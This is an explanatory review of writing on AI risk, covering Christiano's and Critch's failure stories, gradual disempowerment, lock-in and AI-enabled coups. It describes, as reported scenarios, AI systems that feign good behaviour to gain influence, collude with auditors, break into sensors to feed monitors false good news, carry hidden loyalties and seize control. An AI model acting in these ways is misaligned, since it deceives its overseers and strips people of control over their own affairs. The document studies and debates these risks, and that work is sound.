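The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns AIs that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI whose only goal is influence will also score well if it understands that good scores bring it more influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. They could be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence. But developers modify their systems gradually, and may instil decent behaviour before a system is clever enough to benefit from pretending to behave well.

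Once influence-seekers exist, they are hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to the systems that seem nicest, they reward *seeming* nice. Human inspectors eventually fall behind, and automated inspectors come from the same kind of training as the systems they inspect.

Early failures might be small, such as an automated company stealing its customers' money. If people deal efficiently with these, they may never face a medium-sized failure that frightens them into fixing the underlying problem. Meanwhile, the world becomes so dependent on AI that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. When a war, natural disaster or large cyberattack creates an opening, influence-seeking systems stop cooperating, because their influence now depends more on their position after the disaster than on keeping their current roles. Each failure makes others more likely. Christiano also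 described a bloodless version, in which generals discover that nobody carries out their orders.

In this scenario, the lead-up is gradual, but the break is sudden and the outcome is extreme. The weakest point is the claim that the systems would fail together. A commenter objected that the most influential AIs would have the most to lose and so would police one another, just as the world's leaders could all launch coups tomorrow but don't. Another commenter answered with China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power at around the same time without much of a plan. The two came closer to agreeing that the answer depends on how much power each AI has. Coordination seems difficult if each has about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country.

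Another commenter doubted that such futures would stay intermediate and expected them to end at one extreme or the other. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to improve alignment and undo earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would go on to lose nearly everything. The commenter allowed for one exception: AIs might take over the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stayed under human control, leaving a lasting mix of human and machine states. This is one of the few truly intermediate endings in the debate, and it would depend on a lucky balance of power.

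Christiano returned to the first part's theme in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), which is set in a more competent society. Machine learning runs factories, finance and defence. When a financial adviser's AI invests in a fraud or a factory's AI colludes with its auditors, people add penalties, cameras and more audits. This works for a long time. AIs learn that they will be punished for causing visible trouble, and people are healthy, rich and mostly happy, although they no longer understand what the factories are making.

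But every system has learned to prevent *reports* of problems. In the end the machines break into the sensors, seize the data centres and feed the monitoring system endless good news. The humans are dead or completely disempowered. Christiano deliberately wrote a story in which alignment was harder, society more capable and the result worse than he expected, so it was not his central forecast. He guessed that going from a slightly strange world to the final technological explosion might take between three and thirty years, and thought the story much less frightening at the slow end, because people would have time to solve the problems.

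### Competition with nobody in charge

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch shifted attention from the goals of individual AIs to the competition between them. His main story, the "Production Web", starts with software that helps managers run their companies. It works so well that managers hand over most of their work to it, and companies that are slower to do so lose business. Automated firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing start trading with one another. Within a few years they need nothing from outside the group, and they retire their human staff with generous payments.

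The firms' goal is roughly to maximise production. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can show in court that consumers have been harmed. They also trade too fast for regulators to follow. Board members gradually lose track of whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The firms then use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

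Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that keep up by automating themselves, and the ending is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others carry on and that person comes back. Stopping or fixing one company may achieve little, because competition pushes another to take its place. The remedy would have to include weaker competitive pressure and better ways for firms and states to make agreements.

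Takeoff speed matters less in Critch's stories. They all end in extinction, even though control is dispersed in every one and change is gradual in the main ones. In one fast version, automated trading organisations cover the planet with factories a little over a year after their first release. In another story, two countries set their defences to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone.

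Christiano agreed that the scenario was dangerous but disagreed about the cause. He asked why an automated firm that really served its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Such a firm could invest, trade and expand as fast as its competitors, then spend the proceeds on what its owners wanted. Competition helps predict how much the machines will produce, but not how the output will be used. Keeping humans alive would take very little of that output. He thought that firms that let their own shareholders suffocate would be badly misaligned, and that the scenario was dangerous exactly to the extent that the firms were misaligned.

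Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets often with its automated chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the meetings, but the boards fail to reach an agreement. Small errors then add up, because something that goes right 99.99% of the time has almost no chance of going right a million times in a row. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment.

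Another participant doubted that governments would stand by. The United States, its allies and China produced a large share of the world's output, and honest AI advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including the leaders themselves, was about to die. A few powerful states could then force a slowdown, much as they had avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures loosen their control over AI until humans die out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

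The argument depends on whether boards and governments could keep correcting slightly faulty systems indefinitely. If the corrections stay easy, better institutions might be enough. If they become harder as AI improves, as *Another (outer) alignment failure story* suggests, institutions only delay the failure. Researchers were asked in a 2020 survey how likely they found several such scenarios, and the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* later developed the idea of losing control through competition.

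### The classic case under scrutiny

Tom Adamczewski described the change as it happened in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He completed it in February 2019, a month before *What failure looks like* appeared, and published it that May. In his account, Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace kept Bostrom's focus on alignment but did not assume a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Others worried about malicious use, war between great powers, or competition that wears away human values, none of which requires misalignment or a sudden jump.

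Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were less detailed than the old one and that the dangers unrelated to alignment were rarely existential. He also thought it unclear whether Christiano and Grace regarded the harms they described as existential. He asked researchers to say which arguments motivated them, since someone worried about war and someone worried about misaligned software should do different work.

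Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older case for AI risk premise by premise in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He described the usual picture as a "brain in a box", in which one system jumps far ahead in a world with little other advanced AI. He expected abilities to broaden gradually instead. By the time one system could do everything a person can, he thought, it would probably already be far better than people at most tasks, and it would share the world with many other very capable systems.

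Like Adamczewski, Garfinkel thought that gradual progress would let people learn from small failures. He did not think this solved the problem, and mentioned climate change as a danger that people saw coming and still handled badly. But he thought a danger people could see coming was much better than a sudden one, such as the climate changing overnight.

He also had doubts about goals. A central point in the classic argument is that human preferences are too subtle to write down. Engineers can't write down how to recognise a face either, yet they have trained machines to do it. This weakens the claim that AI won't *understand* what people want. It is less relevant to whether AI will care, which is what worries Christiano in the second part of *What failure looks like*.

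Garfinkel's best-known objection is to arguments that count possibilities, such as the argument that the AI people build will probably seize resources because most possible goals would give it reasons to. He compared this to reasoning about aircraft windows. If an aircraft has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, only one of about 10³⁰ arrangements has them all closed, but nobody concludes that aircraft fly with their windows open, because engineers select safe designs. The argument about AI therefore depends on whether the process that produces AI also tends to select safe designs. Christiano's point about rewarding systems that seem nice is a reason to fear that it doesn't.

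Garfinkel still supported more work on AI safety, but he was uneasy about how much money and how many careers depended on the arguments. The carefully written arguments no longer convinced him, and those he found more plausible were mostly in a few recent blog posts.

### A correction, a change of emphasis, or new reasons for an old conclusion?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, writing about the same shift, suggested several explanations. Newcomers might have rejected the original arguments and devised their own. The original authors might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood those authors, and only the emphasis had changed. Ngo thought the first two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. An early advocate replied that any important young field would revise its arguments this much.

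There is good evidence that the shift was partly a change of emphasis. Christiano stated that none of the concerns in *What failure looks like* were new, and Bostrom had already described destructive competition among AIs in 2002. But a change of emphasis can't explain why Christiano and Yudkowsky gave different odds on the same events. At least some researchers were also correcting their earlier expectations, since they reported becoming more optimistic as they came to expect gradual progress.

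A less flattering reading is that researchers kept their conclusion and looked for new arguments when the old ones failed. Whether that is fair depends on how their probabilities changed. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 60%, and the chance of catastrophe at 50% if takeoff is fast and 10% if it is slow. The total risk is 34%. If the researcher then lowers the chance of a fast takeoff to 30% and changes nothing else, the total should fall to 22%. To keep the total at 34%, the researcher would have to raise the risk in a slow takeoff from 10% to about 27%.

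The new stories could justify such an increase only if they revealed dangers that the researcher's original 10% did not already cover. Few people published their estimates in this form both before and after the change, so it is hard to tell who revised their views and who only changed their reasons.

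## How could people lose power gradually, without an AI revolt?

People could lose power without an AI revolt if firms, governments and the media no longer needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers or audiences. This could happen even if every AI did what its operator asked.

Kulveit and colleagues set out this argument in January 2025 and presented it that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Christiano in 2019 and Critch in 2021 had told similar stories, focused mainly on automated firms. Kulveit and colleagues give culture and the state as much attention as the economy, and explain how problems in one of these could stop people from fixing the others.

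### What institutions need from people

In the economy, competition pushes firms to automate, as in Critch's Production Web. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, but this argument is about AI that would do nearly all jobs better than people, including managing companies and deciding where to invest.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) expresses the loss as a formula. Human economic power, *P*ₕ, is the share of all labour income that goes to humans:

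*P*ₕ = *w*ₕ*L*ₕ / (*w*ₕ*L*ₕ + *w*ₐ*L*ₐ)

Here *w* is the wage, *L* is the amount of labour, and the subscripts stand for humans and AGI. The model assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AGI labour grows, so *P*ₕ approaches zero. But the formula counts only income from work. By this measure, a retired billionaire living on dividends has no economic power, although the same paper predicts that power will pass to the people who own the machines.

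The argument about culture is less familiar. AI could come to write most of what people read and provide much of their company. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes most of the case that people could lose power gradually, but thinks it makes a great point about culture. Until now, a culture has had to keep its members productive enough to survive. The followers of a religion that banned farming would have starved. If machines do the farming, a community can survive with almost any beliefs, so harmful ideas can last much longer.

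Governments have depended on people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A ruler who treats them badly enough risks strikes or mutiny. Automated offices and armies remove that risk, and AI also makes it easier to watch people and influence their beliefs. Politicians might still sign the laws, but AI would draft them, advise on them and carry them out. Officials might then start to see human decisions as a source of delay and error.

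*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether civilisation was ever organised around human flourishing, and suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI. This is a fair challenge to optimistic views of the present, but the argument for gradual disempowerment only requires that people with power needed other people's work. For example, a nineteenth-century mine owner who cared nothing for the miners still needed them alive and working.

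### A state that lives on automated firms

Imagine a country that taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%. AI then triples its output, while total wages fall by three quarters.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 15 |
| Profits | 40 | 285 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax on profits | 6 | 42.75 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 47.25 |

The government is richer than ever, but workers now supply less than 10% of its revenue, down from 75%. A general strike, which would once have emptied the treasury, would now barely affect it. Spending on schools and hospitals used to partly pay for itself by making workers more productive, but the government no longer has that reason to spend.

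Suppose a party wins an election by promising to double the tax on profits. The automated firms threaten to move to a neighbouring country. The finance ministry estimates how much revenue it would lose with an AI system it rents from one of those firms. The firms also pay for AI-written news and social media that warn of ruin. The party drops its promise. Nobody has broken the law or rigged a vote, and the citizens may still be comfortable.

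People usually rely on one institution to correct another. They vote for governments that restrain companies, and use newspapers and protest to restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation weakens all these corrections at once, because the firms that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and opinions. Davidson asked why the institutions wouldn't reinforce one another instead, since they start out working reasonably well. Wealthy voters could keep the government responsive to them, and it could in turn protect their wealth. Both outcomes are plausible, and which one happens depends largely on whether people still have an independent income after they lose their wages.

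Economists have begun to model how governments could raise revenue if labour's share of output shrinks. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) start from an economy in which capital receives a share α of output and labour receives 1 − α. A tax on wages at rate τ raises τ(1 − α) of output, which approaches zero as α approaches 1, however high the tax rate. Taxes on consumption can then replace taxes on wages, as long as humans do most of the consuming.

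At a later stage, AGI systems might use most resources for their own purposes, so a tax on human consumption would raise too little. The government would then have to tax the AGI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4%. If the capital grew by 10% a year before tax, people could take 4% and it would still grow by 6%.

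A government that wants to support its people can do so, but it is less clear why it would keep wanting to. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares the problem to that of rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two are better examples of a milder outcome, in which a monarchy gives its citizens a fairly comfortable life but little say in government. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. This supports the paper's advice to pass the new taxes early, though Norwegians also still work and pay income tax.

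The first step in this chain might not happen. According to *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. The think tank considers this highly unlikely, because displaced workers rarely leave the labour market for good. This is a good reason to doubt that the next few years will look like the table, but it is a weaker reply to the long-run argument, which assumes that AI can also do the jobs those workers would move into.

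For some countries, the table is too optimistic. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country that imports its AI, with Britain in mind, and varies the share of AI intellectual property that foreigners own. If 80% of the profits in the table went to foreign owners whom the government could not tax, revenue would fall to about 13, barely half its level before AI. Voters could still control their parliament, but it would be unable to tax most of the profits.

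### Drift and collapse

Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis also begins with small changes, but these are visibly harmful. Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a story set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs and few new ones have replaced them. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance.

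Eventually a moderate shock spreads from one system to the next, much as one failed power station can bring down a grid. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, but each leaves society weaker overall. She uses this scenario to connect researchers who study AI's present harms with those who study extinction, two groups that often talk past each other. In her account, today's harms could be the early stages of an existential catastrophe.

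In the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people's influence can shrink without a breakdown or final shock, even as companies become more productive, governments collect more revenue and entertainment gets better. Backup systems and spare capacity would help in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario by stopping one failure from causing another, but in this gradual process they might only make the automated economy harder to interrupt.

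### Would good advice prevent it?

In the online discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that if every voter, minister and shareholder had a capable, truthful AI adviser, they could ask whether they would regret handing over a decision, and keep control if the answer was yes. One of the paper's authors agreed that it had not directly addressed this objection.

Greenblatt's version relies on selfishness rather than public spirit. Shareholders and politicians want to keep their power, so they would reject any arrangement that their advisers said would take it away. They could let AIs run everything day to day, as long as someone occasionally asked where things were heading. Greenblatt thought some people might use AI to take power from others, but humans would still hold it.

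The replies gave several reasons why a warning might not be enough, including competition. If half of the world's decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty to slow a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race goes on. One of the paper's authors thought the outcome would depend on how much people would have to sacrifice to cooperate. If they would have to sacrifice a lot, they might go ahead even though they understand the danger.

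Another commenter doubted that AI advisers would make their users wiser. A person may want a good future, but also want to avoid arguments and keep cherished beliefs. An AI that serves the more immediate wishes is obedient, even if its user ends up miserable. In the commenter's example, half the officials early in a pandemic ask their AIs how to make testing legal, and half ask how to follow the rules without being embarrassed. Testing may stay illegal even though every AI did what its user asked.

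An AI adviser may also serve interests other than the user's. One reply gave the hypothetical example of someone asking an AI how to avoid disempowerment. The AI answers that the government needs drastic reform, but it declines to help with anything that might destabilise the government and offers mental health advice instead.

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit considers a stronger proposal, in which everyone has an AI that acts for them personally. Companies and governments would have AIs too, and could afford better ones. Somebody who sues a large company today faces a superior legal team, but the lawyers are human and another human might outwit them. A cheap AI would have much less chance against the best one available. Companies also now depend on many separate people, who forget things and misunderstand each other. AI would help them overcome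 this weakness, and Kulveit guesses that it would be easier to upload Google than to upload a person.

He thinks personal representatives would help somewhat, but people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. A commenter proposed combining the two in a government-run assembly where each citizen has an equally powerful AI. Others pointed out that representatives with similar values could coordinate far better than human negotiators do. In the discussion of the original paper, one participant estimated that if only 1% of people took good advice, humans might lose 99% of their control over the future. The participant saw this as a one-time loss that fell short of total disempowerment, because some people would still control something.

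### Owners, voters and kings

Davidson expects that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the humans who own the machines. Even if AIs earned wages, he argues, people could build more computers and run more copies of the AIs until those wages fell to subsistence level, or could tax the wages at more than 50%. Most people might become poor compared with a few owners, but humans would still hold the wealth. He concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument that people could gradually lose power either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power.

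Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is already true, and asked why it would matter more once income came from capital. One reason is that wages act as insurance. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but if everyone lived on investments, anyone who lost them might have nothing else, like a pensioner who loses their pension.

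People can also own something on paper without controlling it. Kulveit pointed out that Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, although the king long ago lost control of how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings lost power through force or the fear of it. Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen Louis XVI overthrown and executed. On this view, owners keep their power until somebody can take it by force, so losing it to AI would resemble an ordinary AI takeover.

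The same commenter admitted that some kings and aristocrats had also changed their minds. The best writers were mostly commoners, and many of them argued for government by the people. The court read them anyway because they were entertaining. AIs that write everybody's favourite books and films could make a case for AI rule in the same way. The commenter hoped they would persuade people only if AI rule was a good idea.

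Votes are spread more widely than shares, because everyone gets one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. That would not be true if AIs could vote too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario where robots become legal persons, join the workforce, and come to outnumber humans as customers and voters. Humans could avoid this by refusing to give robots the vote, but the imaginary country's problem is harder to avoid, because its citizens kept all their votes and still couldn't raise a tax.

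People have handed over decisions before without losing control. Shareholders know little about their companies' daily work, but they usually get their share of the profits, partly because other people understand the business and could replace the managers. As AI takes over the work, there may no longer be people who can do that. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a cycle in which AI speeds up the work until only more AI can keep up, while people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. An army that depended on AI in this way could not switch it off without becoming defenceless.

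There is some evidence that skills fade this way. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) cites doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to look for growths during colonoscopies. When they stopped using it, their detection rate was 21% lower. The paper also offers a mathematical model in which people keep their skills until AI ability reaches about 0.85 on the model's scale, then lose them abruptly and recover them extremely slowly. The threshold comes from the model's assumptions, so it is little help in predicting when a real society would reach such a point. But the model shows how slow improvement in AI could produce a sudden dependence that is hard to undo.

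### How misaligned does the AI have to be?

Davidson thinks the scenario is most distinctive when AI is slightly misaligned. Badly misaligned AI may seize power, while very well aligned AI will warn people and help them. AIs in between don't seek power, but they still flatter their users, hide awkward facts or put some of their effort into their own aims.

He doubts that this middle state would last. Millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human, would have years to improve alignment. They should succeed fairly quickly unless they are sabotaging the work, which would bring back the classic danger. He guesses that *everyone* losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

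Davidson then tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In his story, about 20 companies develop advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. Firms gain an edge by using AIs that devote some resources to the AIs' own projects. People excuse this by coming to believe that AIs deserve to inherit the world, or that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years. They come to prefer AIs that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as insults. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use AIs that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes.

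He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. Cultures often change because older generations die, and he expected people in this future to live much longer. He also thought companies would need truthful AI for any work whose results they could check, and that this truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

Kulveit replied that an AI has to be aligned to someone or something. If a government's AIs are aligned to the government as an institution, the humans inside it may end up approving whatever the AIs decide. If they are aligned to the president, the country becomes a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. One of Kulveit's coauthors described an intermediate case in which a government installs an AI and rival factions keep rewriting its instructions. The AI ends up helping one power structure grow, and everyone else is permanently sidelined.

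Greenblatt agreed that an AI aligned to a target like that could cause an existential catastrophe. He would call such an AI misaligned and Kulveit would not, so part of the dispute is about words. Another part is about how power works. Davidson asked why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would not notice the problem and change the AIs' goals. Kulveit thinks those people have less freedom than they appear to, since a chief executive who stops serving the company's interests, for example, soon loses the job.

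### Would people fight back?

People might see their loss of power coming and resist long before it was complete. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out this kind of conflict. He argues that their accounts include feedback loops that make the danger worse but almost nothing that counteracts it. Borrowing a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, he says that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

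Jedlička adds that expectations can change events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise against it while it is still weak. He calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before any technological one.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that things would end well. Resistance could lead to better laws, or to a war in which each side automates faster. A strike works while the economy still needs workers, so people have the most power to resist early on, when they have the least evidence that they need to. Davidson is less worried and thinks it may make sense to leave much of the problem until later, because a slow process would give people time to understand it and they would have powerful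 AI to help.

### Comfortable and powerless

"Gradual disempowerment" is a process that could end in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues consider the end state an existential catastrophe because people would lose influence globally and permanently. Although the process is gradual, they think it could end in extinction, so the outcome they describe may be as extreme as Yudkowsky's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that humans would be unlikely to survive long after AIs gained control of the future.

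Forecasts often combine these outcomes. One commenter on the paper gave about a 40% probability to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy. That estimate includes futures in which there are no people left, a few people hold great power, or people are rich but have no say in decisions.

People stay comfortable in at least three of the versions. In relative disempowerment, they keep their wealth. In the main version of Davidson's story, they live well while AIs use nearly everything else for purposes that no human values. A commenter on Kulveit's essay about representatives described a third version, where AIs care about humans and look after them as people look after pets. The commenter thought this was a good future and the kind to expect if alignment succeeds.

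Writers who accept such a future have a reasonable case. The European aristocracy lost most of its relative power during the industrial revolution, but many aristocrats lived better afterwards, and so did nearly everyone else. If AIs turn out to be conscious, their lives may count as well. Davidson argues that handing control to aligned AI could be better than keeping it, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On this view, how well people live and whether decisions serve them matter more than whether people make those decisions.

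Others value self-government for its own sake, or care mainly about what humanity could have achieved. They think people kept like pets, however well treated, would have lost something that comfort can't replace. Davidson regards the future in his story as an almost complete waste from the human point of view, although nobody dies in its main version.

Comfortable powerlessness can therefore be both an intermediate outcome and an existential catastrophe. A world that permanently achieves 30% of what was possible has lost a drastic share of its potential but still has considerable value. Davidson's world is harder to classify because it is intermediate if the score depends on how people live, but close to zero if it depends on how much of the universe goes to something humans value.

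An intermediate outcome also has to last. If people's AI guardians had a 1% chance each year of abandoning them, people would have a 37% chance of still being looked after in a century, and about one chance in 23,000 in a millennium. Their comfort would last only if the yearly risk fell close to zero, and without power they would have no way to lower it.

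## Which flawed futures could become permanent with humans still alive?

Writers on lasting but flawed futures mostly describe two kinds. Either a small group of people uses AI to take power and keep it, or a misaligned AI takes over but lets humans live. Such a future could be permanent only if its chance of ending in any given year were extremely small. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of ending of about one in 1.4 million. No government has been nearly that stable. The argument for permanence is that AI could remove most of what has brought governments down, including rulers' deaths, disloyal officials, foreign armies and new inventions.

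### How AI could hold an arrangement in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, says that a feature of the world locks in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities has a real chance afterwards. By this definition, a society can be locked in even if it swings between booms and slumps forever, or if its rulers could change course at any time but never will.

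MacAskill retells their main mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his example, one country dominates the world after AGI arrives and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution, watch for anyone building robots that don't, and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. It also stores copies of the AGI in many places. The AIs that do the daily work keep learning, which could change their goals, so the government periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

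Copies protect well against accidents. Suppose the government keeps ten copies, has a 1% chance of losing each one in a given year, and replaces any it loses. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. But copies don't protect against a mistake they all share. If the original misinterprets a clause, every backup will too, so checking with a reloaded original won't catch the error.

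A ruler's death has often started a struggle over succession, which AI could prevent. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely. He could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler who chose to die could still pick the next generation's values, because most new minds would probably be AIs with designed preferences, and parents or governments might eventually choose children's preferences too. MacAskill therefore expects the subjects of such a dictatorship to support it sincerely, and a ruler who was certain of their loyalty wouldn't need to spy on them.

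Free societies could make their values permanent in the same way. If moral progress happens partly because children disagree with their parents, a democracy that designs its children to share its norms will lose that source of change. Adults might also make their own beliefs permanent. A believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and party members might do the same to prove their loyalty.

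Lock-in can happen without a single power controlling the world. Two powers that could inspect each other's AIs might agree to a treaty and have AGIs enforce it. A balance of power could also last if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought suggests that this may be true between star systems, in which case whoever settled a system first could keep it. The rules for dividing up the stars, such as an auction or first come, first served, would then affect who holds power for as long as civilisation lasts. People might have to choose those rules early, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

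A government wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. If it can secure itself for ten years, it can use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power keeps falling. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of holding power forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually.

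### Would it really last?

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called his treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it. He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write *AGI and Lock-in*. That report is much more thorough, but the machines and governments it describes are still hypothetical.

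The usual objection to the idea of a permanent future is that almost every regime has fallen and most values have changed. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. But the ball settles because friction slows it, so the comparison helps only if something will slow history too. His main candidate is "technological maturity", the point at which a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can. Until then, a new weapon could upset any balance of power. Castles and trenches each gave defenders an advantage until attackers found a way to overcome it.

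Preserving a goal also doesn't settle how to apply it. The people who write a constitution can't foresee every kind of mind or technology it will have to cover, so a faithful AGI would have to decide what they would have wanted. Two equally faithful AGIs might decide differently. A regime could try to avoid this by banning any line of thought that might change its values, but the ban would probably hold back science. A rival that allowed free inquiry might then overtake it, unless the regime governed the whole world.

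Someone would also have to try to make a flawed future permanent. MacAskill thinks this is likely, because rulers have so often tried to eliminate competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. But the example only partly supports him, because the Church lost much of northern Europe to the Reformation less than two centuries later. Preserving a set of beliefs seems harder than wiping one out, so permanence would depend on AI making preservation easier.

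MacAskill estimates that about two thirds of the expected variance in the future's value will remain in 2100. He thinks events this century will remove the other third, mostly through something other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### A coup that needs few people

A coup today can fail because enough soldiers and officials refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could make those people unnecessary. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AIs loyal to the president personally. A company executive could hide a secret loyalty in AI systems that the army later installs, and those systems could pass the loyalty on to the successors they help train. A few people could also gain sole use of the most capable AI and have it plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer networks.

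Power could also concentrate without a coup, through the processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Unlike those processes, a coup is deliberate, so there is a culprit who could, at least in principle, be caught.

Concentrated power is a central worry in Boaz Barak's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), which reviews how the next decade or so could go badly for the United States or for humanity. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out that AI tax inspectors would not leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents. Existing laws were written without such tools in mind, and courts and legislatures have been slower than the executive to adapt to AI. Barak also considers catastrophic misuse, misaligned AI, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" with no single cause.

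Barak is less worried about extreme inequality on its own, because he thinks voters in serious economic pain will force the government to respond as long as elections still work. His argument therefore depends on democracy surviving. Automated firms might weaken democracy through taxes and lobbying, as in the imaginary country whose voters couldn't raise a tax on profits.

One possible safeguard is to build AIs that refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak wants AI systems to have good character but thinks relying on it here is "doomed to fail". An AI in a classified facility can't go home, read the news and work out what its orders are for. Armies will also demand systems that follow predictable rules. And Barak doesn't want an "AI Snowden" deciding which secrets to publish.

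Barak would rather give strong AI to legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens so they can monitor the government. An AI inspector could read many more secret documents than a human inspector, since its operators could erase its memory afterwards. But the inspectors would have to be in place before anyone attempted a takeover, and Barak complains that many people still prefer to "bury their head in the sand" about what AI can do.

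Protecting against one danger can increase another. If governments restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations to keep it away from terrorists, those organisations will find it easier to seize power. Giving everyone access makes a coup harder but may make it easier for someone to create a plague at home.

Barak thinks the most likely bad outcome is the hot mess, which he compares to the start of the First World War, rather than a planned seizure of power. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and then terrorists use it in an attack. A frightened American government reserves the best models for national security and AI research, and China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. Barak does not claim that any of this would be permanent, and he expects the coming years to turn out very well.

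### A ruler with nothing to fear

A permanent ruler might not make people's lives miserable. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Davidson expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and notes that humans in power have done terrible things. But he adds that such people often behave badly because they benefit from it, and that a world leader with astonishing technology and abundant wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone.

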